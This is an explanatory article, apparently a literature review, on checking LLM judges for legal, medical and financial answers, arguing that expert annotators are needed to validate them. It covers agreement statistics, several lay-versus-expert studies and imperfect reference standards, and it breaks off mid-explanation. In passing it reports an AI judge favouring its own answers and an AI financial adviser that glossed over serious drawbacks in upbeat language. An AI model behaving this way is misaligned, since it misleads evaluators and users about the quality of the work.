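# Why automated evaluation of language model applications in law, medicine and finance needs domain experts as annotators

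## How an automated evaluation is built and where experts enter it

Developers who build software on large language models need to check how good its answers are, both at the start and each time they rewrite a prompt or switch models. Reading every answer soon becomes impractical. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a benchmark that put 737 free-text questions to 15 models, which produced 11,055 answers to grade. Automated evaluation uses a program to do most of the grading. Today the program is often an LLM judge, a large language model that receives an answer and grading instructions and returns a verdict.

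In law, medicine and finance, someone first has to check that the judge grades well, and few people are qualified to do so. This is the work of annotators, who grade or label outputs or write the material that the judge grades against. A domain expert is an annotator with professional training and practice in the field, such as a lawyer who grades contract advice. A lay annotator, such as a crowd worker, lacks that training.

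### A contract-review assistant, from question to score

Robin AI, a legal software company, worked with Amazon Web Services to build an evaluation for an assistant that answers questions about commercial contracts. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem et al., 2025) describes the evaluation. Lawyers review contracts when, for example, a client wants to buy a company and needs to know what obligations come with it. Subject matter experts wrote roughly 1,000 questions for nine types of contract, from leases to shareholders' agreements. For each question they also wrote a reference answer, which is a correct answer to compare the assistant's answer against.

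One question asks for the payment terms of a services agreement. The assistant replied that the terms depend on a schedule in another document, and that a customer who pays by invoice has 45 days from receipt unless the order form says otherwise. The LLM judge splits such a reply into assertions and tags each one. Here it tagged two assertions as correct and the remark about the order form as irrelevant. The evaluation also listed one item as missing, the supplier's right to suspend its services if the customer pays late, except where the parties are in dispute over the payment.

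The scores are ratios of tag counts. Correctness is the number of correct assertions divided by correct plus incorrect ones, so this reply scores 2/2. Precision divides the correct assertions by correct plus irrelevant ones, and recall divides them by correct plus missing ones. Both are 2/3 here, so the combined relevance score is 0.67. A developer would publish the averages of these scores over all the questions. A customer who read only the correctness score would not learn that the assistant had left out the supplier's right to stop work.

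Some evaluators reject averaging across dimensions. Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, had four small models draft contract clauses and rated 8,869 of them for severity of defects, from 1 to 5, on nine dimensions. Each clause's final rating was its worst rating on any dimension. One of their examples shows the problem with averaging. The clause caps the provider's liability at the fees paid but omits the usual exceptions for fraud, confidentiality and infringement of intellectual property. It is clear and grammatical, and an average would give it credit for that. Under the worst-rating rule, about 59% of the clauses were rated 3 or 4, levels that range from ambiguous to potentially unenforceable.

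### Why counting shared words fails

Before LLM judges, developers scored long answers mainly by word overlap with a reference answer. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how many of the output's words and short phrases also occur in the reference. ROUGE, from research on summaries, mostly measures how much of the reference appears in the output.

If a reference answer reads "Customer must pay each invoice within 45 days of receipt", an output that wrongly replaces 45 with 54 still shares nine of the reference's ten words, while the correct paraphrase "The client has 45 days from getting the bill" shares only two. The problem is worse for longer answers because there are more acceptable ways to write them. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) reported that one form of ROUGE could not separate valid long answers from invalid ones. *All for law and law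 for all* (2025), which tested a legal research system, dropped ROUGE because it gave low scores to correct paraphrases and favoured length.

On Robin AI's own contracts, BLEU and ROUGE scores correlated with the lawyers' grades at only 0.05 to 0.14, where 1 would be perfect correspondence and 0 none. Other legal tasks give higher correlations. In *KoBLEX* (2025), a set of Korean legal questions, BLEU reached 0.52 and ROUGE 0.32, compared with 0.85 for a metric that uses a language model. *BenGER* (2026) found correlations of about 0.70 between overlap metrics and blind human grades on 45 solutions to German law cases. The graders worked from the same reference solution as the metrics, which probably explains part of the correlation. Correcting for length weakened the correlation but did not eliminate it. Overlap can therefore sometimes be used to rank a batch of answers roughly, but it still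 can't be used to tell 45 days from 54 in the one answer a client relies on.

### The three formats of an LLM judge

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe the basic mechanism in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*. The developer combines the item to be evaluated with a prompt, and the model generates an evaluation, which may be a number, a label or a sentence of explanation.

In the scoring format, the judge sees one answer and grades it, say from 1 to 5 for completeness. The grades are easy to average but have no fixed meaning. Drawing on their work validating financial applications, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) warn in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* that one judge's 4 may be another's 2.

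In the pairwise format, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. People find this easier too. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked practising attorneys to assess model-written work on 30 legal tasks, using different prompts to create three quality levels. The attorneys' pairwise choices closely matched the intended order (a rank correlation of 0.91). Their scores against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, barely matched it (0.15) and took more than twice as long. Real answers may not differ as evenly as these artificial levels did. Pairwise judging is also limited because the better of two answers from a contract assistant may still be unfit to send to a client. The order in which the judge sees the answers can also affect its choice, so careful evaluators run each pair in both orders.

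In the pass-or-fail format, the judge answers a yes-or-no question. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) has a judge compare each clause that a model extracted from a contract with an expert's annotation of that contract, and return "supported" or "contradicted". The judge has to check numbers, dates, whether a duty is mandatory, whether a statement is positive or negative, and whether the model kept any exceptions. This format suits a firm that has to decide whether to let an answer through.

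### Four points where expertise enters

Experts first contribute by choosing the questions. For a second test, on a public set of contracts, Enguehard and colleagues had in-house lawyers select 150 questions. The lawyers prioritized harder questions, such as those about exceptions to restrictions on competition, over easy ones, such as which law governs. Lay annotators would supply the questions that occur to a general reader. Those have some value because clients ask them too, but a test with only such questions would leave out the clauses that lawyers check because they cause disputes.

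Someone must then write down what a good answer contains. For *LexRubric*, a benchmark of Chinese legal questions, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had legal experts write a reference answer to each question and then a rubric. For the payment question, the writer has to know that a right to suspend services is relevant to payment, even if it appears elsewhere in the contract. A lay annotator might copy the payment clause accurately but leave out the right to suspend, and a judge relying on that reference would accept an answer with the same omission as complete. The expertise can also come from existing material. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a study of a Japanese legal model, took its checklists from official commentary on model contracts, which a drafting committee prepared under lawyers' supervision.

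In judge validation, experts label a sample of real outputs once the judge is running, so that the developer can compare its verdicts with theirs. An expert label is one expert's recorded verdict on one output. In *PLawBench* (2026), another Chinese legal benchmark, three legal experts graded the answers to at least 10% of the questions in each area. The researchers then tried three models as judges and kept the one whose scores best matched the experts'. Lay annotators can label outputs quickly, but they would mostly record whether an answer seems clear, relevant and confident. Their labels may also overstate the judge's accuracy. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human ratings across 20 datasets, and on graded scales every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Most of those datasets concern ordinary language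 tasks, so the study does not establish how large the gap is in law or medicine.

Experts enter last at the audit after launch. Enguehard and colleagues propose to clear an answer automatically if the judge gives it full marks for correctness and at least 0.80 for relevance, and to send the rest to lawyers. They estimate that this would save up to half the review time on their own data. The payment answer, at 0.67, would go to a lawyer. But if the judge had missed the absent right of suspension, the answer would have scored 0.80 and been cleared, so an audit has to include cleared answers as well as flagged ones. Narayanan and Singh planned to review about 10% of outputs manually, combining a stratified sample with exceptions and high-severity cases. A lay auditor could confirm that a quoted passage occurs in the contract, but could hardly tell whether it settles the question.

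Audits also have to be repeated, because a judge model can grade differently after an update. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, cites a test on essays in which model updates changed a judge's severity by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

### Measuring agreement

Judge validation needs a number for how well the judge and the expert match. The obvious one is percent agreement, the share of outputs on which they give the same verdict. Suppose a lawyer and an LLM judge each accept or reject the same 100 answers from the contract assistant:

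| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 85 | 5 |
| Judge rejects | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 85 + 5 answers, or 90%. That sounds high, but both accept nine answers in ten, and two people who accepted that often at random would agree most of the time anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By chance, the judge and the lawyer would both accept 81% of the answers (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A judge that accepted every answer without reading it would also agree with this lawyer 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

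For a law firm, the right-hand column matters most. The judge passed five of the ten answers the expert rejected, so its sensitivity, the share of bad answers it catches, is 50%. Its specificity, the share of good answers it passes, is 94% (85 of 90). All these figures are measured against the expert labels, so errors in the labels distort every one of them.

In LexRubric, the judge agreed with legal experts on 79.36% of rubric items, compared with 90% in the invented case, but its kappa was higher, at 0.589. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%, which left far more room to do better than guessing than in the invented case. Percent agreement can be compared across evaluations only when their mix of good and bad answers is similar.

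Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa, can handle more than two annotators, missing labels and graded scales. Gwet's coefficient estimates chance agreement differently from kappa, so it falls less when almost every item belongs to one category. For the 100 answers in the table above, alpha is 0.45 and Gwet's coefficient is 0.88. Readers learn little from a coefficient if its name or the underlying counts are missing. Many studies report correlations for graded scores, but as Nagl points out, a judge can give every answer three points too many and still achieve a perfect correlation.

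### Reliability and validity

High agreement does not guarantee that a score measures what it is meant to measure. In measurement theory, a score is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result, and valid if it measures the intended quality. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) connects reliability with random error and validity with systematic error. A judge that always overlooks missing suspension rights is reliable on that point, so repeating the test would not expose the fault.

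In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured separately how often automated judges keep their verdict when they should and how often they change it when they should. They made small edits to scientific claims. Some edits left the right verdict unchanged, while others changed it, for instance by replacing "may improve" with a much stronger statement. Human annotators decided which edits changed the right verdict. With the threshold set so that all seven judges were about equally stable, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of those where they should have. The study did not test contracts, though the edits resemble changing "may" to "shall".

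A stronger judge does not necessarily help. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), a judge checked a system of several AI agents for false statements. It flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, even when one agent was only reporting another's mistake. Three capable judges made the same error when the researchers scored them in the same way, because the question itself was flawed.

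For the same reason, agreement among judge models is weak evidence that their judgments are valid. LexRubric tried three other models in place of its original judge, and each put about 99% of pairs of tested models in the same order as the original. In a smaller comparison of six models, human experts agreed with the original judge's order on 90% of pairs.

Comparing an automated judge's scores with people's is better evidence, provided the people can recognise a good answer. Bavaresco and colleagues caution that humans and models may agree because they share a bias. Experts also differ among themselves. In the study by Enguehard and colleagues, two legal experts graded the assistant's answers on a five-point scale and agreed on 77% of them for correctness and 53% for relevance. A judge can hardly be expected to match both experts, so its agreement with them should be measured against expert-expert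 agreement, which is how often qualified annotators agree with each other on the same items. The practical question is then when a judge's score reflects what a competent professional would say.

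## What non-experts miss when they rate specialised answers

Lay annotators are cheaper and easier to find than domain experts, and they can judge some parts of a specialised answer well.

### What a lay annotator can see

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, put the same questions about UK law to ChatGPT and to lawyers. In one case, a landlord had verbally agreed to a tenant's dog but was now threatening eviction under a "no pets" clause. ChatGPT replied that spoken consent could count as a waiver or variation of the contract if the tenant had evidence of it. The lawyer called this a hard argument to make and cited a Supreme Court ruling that upholds clauses allowing changes only in writing. If the lease has such a clause, the landlord's promise may not help the tenant much.

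A lay annotator can see that ChatGPT's reply is fluent and confident, has a suitable length and tone, names two statutes and recommends a housing charity, but nothing in the reply shows that the tenant should first check what the lease says about changes.

Lay annotators may miss errors that sound plausible. A legal answer may give a tenant in Glasgow the rules that apply in London. A medical answer may repeat the old American advice to withhold peanuts from infants at high risk of allergy until the age of three, although current guidelines recommend introducing them in the first year. An accounting answer may record research spending as an asset where international standards require the company to treat it as an expense. With enough time and a search engine, a lay annotator might catch some of these errors. Omissions are harder to catch because there is no claim to look up, and the annotator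 must already know what a complete answer contains.

Evidence on whether LLM judges notice omissions is limited. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, cites an earlier experiment on 270 medical questions in which a model agreed with human annotators about missing content 89% of the time. This raw agreement rate could be high just because most answers omit nothing important. The 2026 study still lists as an open question whether a judge can assess the completeness of open-ended answers as well as skilled clinicians can.

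### Dietitians, psychologists and a GPT-4 judge

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared one LLM judge with both experts and lay users on the same material. They wrote 25 questions in dietetics and 25 in mental health, and generated one answer to each with GPT-4o and another with the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists, with an average of 9.6 and 15.2 years of experience respectively, picked the better answer to each question in their own field and explained why. GPT-4 judged the answers first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to adopt an expert persona. In a follow-up, ten lay users per field from the crowdsourcing site Prolific also picked the better answer overall.

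| Agreement on the better answer overall | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Judge with experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge with experts, expert persona | 68% | 64% |
| Judge with lay users | 80% | 80% |
| Judge with lay users, expert persona | 76% | 76% |

The judge agreed with lay users more often than with experts. Giving it an expert persona narrowed the gap from 16 points to 8 in dietetics and from 20 to 12 in mental health, partly by reducing its agreement with lay users.

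The experts' explanations are more informative than the percentages. One dietitian objected that an answer attributed an increased health risk to carbohydrates alone. Another rejected an answer for someone with diabetes, saying it was far more important to explain the dangers of the very low-carbohydrate ketogenic diet. The dietitians also flagged errors about allergens. Psychologists objected to premature diagnoses and to treatments without good evidence. One answer gave a user a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms, which a psychologist called "harmful, bad" because patients then arrive with a fixed idea of themselves that may be wrong. Another psychologist noticed that an answer to a parent included no referral to a professional, which made the parent seem responsible for the therapy.

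According to Szymanski and colleagues, the LLM judge often overlooked harms and gaps in the answers, and its explanations tended to repeat details from the question and the answers. It also treated extra detail as clarity, while the experts often preferred brevity. One psychologist pointed out that a long list of symptoms might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

This was an early, small study, and its judge is now several generations old. The judge's overall percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that the researchers reduced each panel to one verdict per question. If so, the gap between 64% and 80% in dietetics is only four questions out of 25. The researchers report p < 0.0001, but a test could hardly produce so low a value from so few questions unless it counted each rater's choice as separate evidence. They also compared the judge with experts on narrower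 aspects, using only about ten comparisons for each figure. For example, agreement with psychologists on clarity fell from 70% to 40% under the expert persona, which may be a difference of three comparisons.

The study also does not report how often lay users and experts agreed with each other, so lay users might have chosen badly, or they might have chosen well on the questions where the judge and the experts disagreed. Other experiments test lay judgment more directly.

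### Lay judgment in medicine, law and finance

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer questions from the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, which the researchers then sorted into high accuracy (56%) and low accuracy (44%). In the main experiment, 96 lay participants each read ten questions, each with one answer, without knowing who had written it. They called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers, though the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Participants were also about as willing to follow low-accuracy advice as a doctor's.

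The "low accuracy" category was broad, though, and included answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe", so some were doubtful rather than clearly wrong. The physicians may also have been too strict. Three of the four belonged to a group that knew which answers came from AI, and this group rated the AI answers significantly lower than the doctors'. Six other physicians, who did not know the source, found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the doctors' answers were hurried posts with typing errors, and lay participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand (3.97 out of 5, against 4.48 for the low-accuracy AI answers). The lay participants may therefore have judged validity partly by how easy the answers were to read.

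The pattern is similar with newer models. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had five physicians and ten lay people rate answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 patient questions. The physicians clearly distinguished between the models, rating ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness and lowest for potential harm. The lay people rated all three favourably, with little difference between them. However, only the physicians rated accuracy. The lay people rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. The experiment is therefore good evidence that lay trust cannot substitute for an accuracy rating, but it did not test whether lay people could judge accuracy.

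Schneiders and colleagues compared legal advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers on 18 traffic, planning and property cases. Fifty lay participants who did not know the source rated their confidence in acting on the advice at 7.23 out of 9 for ChatGPT and 6.74 for the lawyers. In a second experiment, 78 people gave ratings of 7.08 and 6.82. Another 50 participants knew the source and rated the two almost equally (7.42 and 7.30). A further 110 people tried to tell the two kinds of advice apart and scored 0.59 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

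A preference for longer answers cannot explain this result, since ChatGPT's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170. But ChatGPT's language was more complex, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality. Nobody assessed the accuracy of the advice, so preferring ChatGPT's answers was not necessarily a mistake. But in one published example, a council had rejected a homeowner's coloured metal fence, and ChatGPT advised the homeowner to comply. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits normally needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. A homeowner who followed ChatGPT's advice might give up a fence that the law allows.

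*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) compares users' opinions of a financial adviser with the quality of its guidance. Sixty-four people recruited at a university each acted out an investor's profile, discussed four stocks with an adviser built on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model, and then ranked the stocks. A financial expert had already scored how well each stock suited the profile, so the correlation between the participant's ranking and the expert's measured how well the adviser had guided the participant.

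An adviser that considered the client's preferences achieved a correlation of 0.31, against 0.11 for one that did not. Participants rated the two about the same on six of seven questions, including whether the adviser understood their needs, and noticed a difference only in the financial knowledge it provided. In a second comparison, between adviser personalities, participants were more willing to use an extroverted adviser again than a conscientious one (5.46 against 4.88 out of 7), although the extroverted adviser's guidance was worse (a correlation of 0.12 against 0.26). It used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks. A ranking of four stocks is a coarse measure, and the paper does not mark the gap in guidance between the two personalities as statistically significant, but the higher ratings clearly did not go to better advice.

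Competence is easier to test on questions with a single correct number. On a sample of 200 questions from *FinQA* (2021), which require calculations from company reports, two finance professionals got 91% right on average and crowd workers got 51%. The professionals agreed with each other on 93% of answers, and the crowd workers on about 60%. *ConvFinQA* (2022), which arranges such questions into conversations, found a similar gap, at 89% and 47%. If lay annotators made errors at a similar rate when labelling answers, they would also distort the measured accuracy of any judge tested against their labels.

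Grading may be easier than calculating, however, especially with help. For *FinanceMath* (2023), two non-experts answered 50 financial problems and got 58% right unaided, while two holders of the CFA, a qualification for investment analysts, got 73%. When all four could correct their answers using textbooks and the internet, the figures rose to 84% and 92%. Four people are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap shrank from 15 points to 8. Lay annotators may therefore do much better when they have a reference answer written by someone competent.

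### Whether judges have lay tastes

Szymanski and colleagues hypothesised that their judge agreed more with lay users than with experts because of how language models are trained. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Most of these people are not experts in the subject, so a model might learn lay preferences and apply them when it grades. If so, validating a judge against lay labels would be particularly misleading, because the judge and the annotators would make the same mistakes and their agreement would look like accuracy.

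Some evidence suggests that models' judgments are closer to non-experts' than to experts'. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) gave models legal questions that earlier researchers had put to both lay people and legal professionals from elite law schools. Most models' answers were closer to the lay people's. The models were giving their own opinions in that study rather than grading anyone's work. But Bavaresco and colleagues, in their comparison across 20 datasets, also found that models' ratings on graded scales were closer to non-experts'.

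A more recent experiment suggests the opposite. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to people who were venting or seeking advice on Reddit, with instructions to act as a friend, as a therapist or in no particular role. They studied endorsement, in which a reply accepts the user's account of what happened and who is to blame. This can feel supportive while reinforcing an interpretation that feeds the distress. Two LLM judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the replies for nine behaviours that the researchers had defined with a clinical psychologist. Two clinically trained annotators did the same for 60 replies, and 94 lay people rated replies using a simplified form.

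The judges agreed with the average of the two trained annotators at weighted kappas of 0.63 to 0.72, but with the lay average at only 0.30 to 0.42. By majority vote, the lay raters detected 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained annotators had marked. That is a sensitivity of 60%, though with so few instances the true figure could plausibly lie between 42% and 75%. Their specificity was 86%. They also rated the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4), although the friend's contained more endorsement and offered fewer alternative views of the situation. Even the trained annotators agreed on endorsement at a kappa of only 0.40, so it was difficult for anyone to recognise.

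Research on ordinary language tasks also counts against the hypothesis. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two judges agreed more with experts than with crowd workers on every criterion except fluency. For consistency, one judge, Gemma 3, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65 with the experts, while the crowd's was −0.35, worse than chance. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with human coders and 165 crowd workers on text-labelling tasks. The models agreed with the coders about as much as the coders agreed with each other, and the crowd workers consistently agreed with the coders less.

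Models can also differ from both experts and lay people. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how broadly people and models interpreted scientific conclusions. Psychologists and biomedical researchers interpreted them more narrowly than lay people did, while ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 interpreted them more broadly than lay people did. Both models also found the conclusions more credible than lay people did. Lay preferences alone seem unlikely to explain why the models' interpretations were further from the experts' than lay people's were.

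None of these experiments varied the feedback used in training, so none tests the proposed cause. A direct test would tune one copy of a model on lay preferences and another on expert preferences, then compare them as judges. A simpler possible explanation for the 2024 result is that GPT-4 and the lay users, who both had to say which answer was better overall, rewarded visible qualities such as detail. Chi and colleagues asked their judges about specific behaviours, and the clinical knowledge in the definitions may have helped them, although lay raters with a version of the same definitions still missed much of the endorsement. The resemblance between judges and lay people seems to depend on the model and the question it is asked, and is not a general property of LLM judges.

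An automated judge can agree with experts more than lay people do and still differ from them substantially. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), three current judges generally agreed with clinical specialists about which AI system was best but not about the order of the rest. Average rank correlations were 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.65 between medical experts and a DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge. The experts tended to focus on clinically relevant errors, while the judge relied more on overlap with the reference answer and often missed errors of context, much as GPT-4 had missed harms two years earlier.

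Automated evaluation does better on some other tasks. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 compared pairs of AI-written research reports and agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. However, the test had just ten pairs, and the experts disagreed so often that exceeding their agreement rate is a low standard.

### Where lay ratings are the right measure

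A hospital that sends patients AI-written explanations needs to know whether patients understand them, which a physician can only guess. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) therefore had physicians rate accuracy, style and precision, and patients rate trust, comprehension and emotional tone. The two sets of ratings can conflict. Afolabi and colleagues found that lay people had more trouble understanding the ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete. An evaluation using only physicians would have favoured answers that some patients could not follow.

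In the study of summaries, lay annotators' fluency ratings agreed with the experts' less than chance would predict, even though fluency seems an obvious criterion to leave to lay annotators. Which group to believe depends on the intended reader. A summary for the public should be judged by how easily the public can read it, not by what a professional editor thinks of the prose.

The lay annotators also have to resemble the people who will use the application. The annotators in the study by Afolabi and colleagues were about 25 on average, and all had a degree or were studying for one. They may find a medication leaflet clear that an older patient with less schooling would not. Self-reported understanding is also weak evidence, as Shekar and colleagues' participants gave high marks for clarity to answers that physicians considered inaccurate. A stricter test would be to ask readers what they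 would do after reading the answer, and have a clinician check whether that is safe.

An expert can establish that an answer is wrong, but not how many people would act on it. Ratings of lay confidence, like those Schneiders and colleagues collected, could also help a developer decide which expert-identified errors to fix first.

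## How annotator mistakes change the measured quality of a judge

When a human label used to validate a judge is wrong, a correct verdict from the judge counts as a mistake, and a verdict that repeats the annotator's mistake counts as a success. The first effect lowers the judge's measured quality and the second raises it. Which effect is larger cannot be determined from the agreement rate alone.

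### Independent and shared errors

Suppose annotators label answers as pass or fail and are right with probability a, while the judge is right with probability j. They agree when both are right. They also agree when both are wrong, because with only two possible verdicts, two wrong ones must be the same. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely, then

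agreement = ja + (1 − j)(1 − a)

Suppose a judge grades answers as pass or fail and is right 95% of the time, while the annotators it is checked against are right 75% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the judge and annotators are both right on 71.25% of answers and both wrong on 1.25%, so they agree on 72.5%. Even a perfect judge would agree with these annotators only 75% of the time, so a developer who required 90% agreement would reject both judges.

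Independent annotator errors shrink the measured difference between judges, but the better judge still scores higher on average as long as the annotators are right more than half the time. With these annotators, a ten-point difference in accuracy becomes a five-point difference in agreement, and the developer needs roughly four times as many labels to detect it.

Errors that a judge shares with the annotators can reverse the ranking of two judges. A second judge that copies every mistake the annotators make will agree with them 100% of the time but be right only 75% of the time. A developer who chose by agreement would pick it over the judge that is right 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa would not correct this, since the copying judge would score the maximum of 1.

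A worse judge can score higher than a better one even if it shares only some of the annotators' mistakes. If c is the share of answers on which both the judge and the annotators are wrong, agreement equals a + j − 1 + 2c. On 100 answers, annotators and a judge that are each right 75% of the time make 25 mistakes each. If the errors were independent, about six would coincide and agreement would be 62.5%. If 12 coincide, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between the errors, agreement is 74% and the worse judge scores higher than the better one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports 0.39 among nine. Both figures compare models with each other. The correlation between a judge's errors and those of lay annotators probably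 varies by task, since the evidence on whether judges resemble lay people is mixed.

Some shared errors come from the way people label. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, discusses studies that test a program against dentists who read the same X-ray. If the X-ray doesn't show the disease, both will miss it. An annotator who has only the text of an answer is in a similar position to the judge. Developers can also cause shared errors. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that this pulls annotators towards it.

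### What diagnostic testing already knows

Medical statisticians have long studied this problem, which they call the imperfect reference standard. They assess a new test by comparing it with an established one, which also misdiagnoses some patients. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that independent errors in the reference tend to make a classifier look worse than it is, while strongly correlated errors tend to make it look better.

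A constructed example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives exact figures. A fifth of the patients have the disease. The reference test detects only half of them, but never raises a false alarm. The same arithmetic applies if bad answers replace sick patients, annotators replace the reference test and an LLM judge replaces the new one:

| | True value | Measured, independent errors | Measured, errors on bad answers correlated at 0.4 |
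|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| Judge's specificity | 90% | 82.2% | 84% |

Of 1,000 answers, 200 are bad, and the annotators flag 100 of those. If the judge's errors are independent of the annotators' errors, the judge catches 80 of the 100 flagged answers, so its measured sensitivity is correct. It also appears to raise 160 false alarms, but 80 of these are bad answers that the annotators missed. A developer who rewrote the judge's prompt to eliminate all these apparent false alarms would make it miss real faults. If the errors are correlated, the judge catches 96 of the 100 flagged answers and so appears to catch nearly every bad answer, but it catches fewer of the ones the annotators missed.

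Annotator mistakes sometimes distort a comparison between two judges less than they distort the measured quality of one. In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference caused only limited bias in the difference between two tests' sensitivity and specificity. The bias became strong only when one test's errors correlated closely with the reference's and the other's did not. A developer faces this problem when comparing two judges if only one of them shares lay annotators' blind spots.

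If statisticians know how often the reference is wrong, they can sometimes correct for it. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two correction methods. In one clinical dataset, a cell test for precancerous lesions was assessed against biopsy, which has a sensitivity of 0.74. The better method raised the cell test's estimated sensitivity from 0.65 to 0.89, while the other lowered it to 0.50. The better method was accurate in simulations with independent errors, but it could produce impossible values, such as a sensitivity above 1, when the condition affected fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients. Both methods failed when the errors were clearly correlated.

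Another obstacle for LLM judges is that a developer usually measures how often lay annotators are wrong by having experts relabel some of their work, and could use those expert labels to test the judge directly.

### Why more lay annotators do not solve the problem

A common remedy for unreliable labels is to collect several per answer and take the majority, which works well when annotators make mistakes independently. If five annotators are each right 75% of the time, at least three are right about 90% of the time. With 25 annotators, the majority is right more than 99% of the time.

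Each annotator may have only a 0.2 probability of noticing an error such as a missing warning about a drug interaction. A majority of five annotators would then flag the answer about 6% of the time, because at least three must notice the error. A single annotator would catch it 20% of the time, and a majority of 25 would catch it less than 0.1% of the time.

Both kinds of answer can occur in the same dataset. Suppose a fifth of the answers contain such an error, and annotators are right 89% of the time on the rest. Their overall accuracy is still about 75%, but a majority of five is right 80% of the time instead of 90%. Adding annotators would not raise that figure much, because the majority already judges nearly all the easy answers correctly and nearly all the hard ones incorrectly. The labels would also look more dependable, since a new panel would mostly give the same verdicts.

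The 18th-century mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, but his theorem assumes that each voter is right more often than not and that they vote independently. The missing warning violates the first condition. Panels often violate the second as well, and statisticians can express the loss as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between errors)

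Kohli had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if they had voted independently. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

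Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide four to six effective votes on such tasks, so people appear to share fewer errors than models do. But Kohli defines the right answer as the majority verdict of 100 annotators, so a mistake that most of them make counts as correct. The estimate therefore misses the kind of shared error that matters most in specialised fields.

One alternative is to flag an answer if any of the five annotators objects. This would catch the missing warning 67% of the time. But if each annotator also wrongly objects to 10% of good answers, the panel would flag 41% of the good answers, and someone qualified would have to review the flagged answers.

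### From a wrong label to a published figure

Developers often use a judge to estimate how common a fault is, for example the share of a medical chatbot's answers that are harmful. The raw share that the judge flags is usually wrong, because the judge misses some harmful answers and flags some harmless ones. If the true rate is t, then

flagged rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

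The first term counts the harmful answers that the judge catches and the second its false alarms. Solving for t gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

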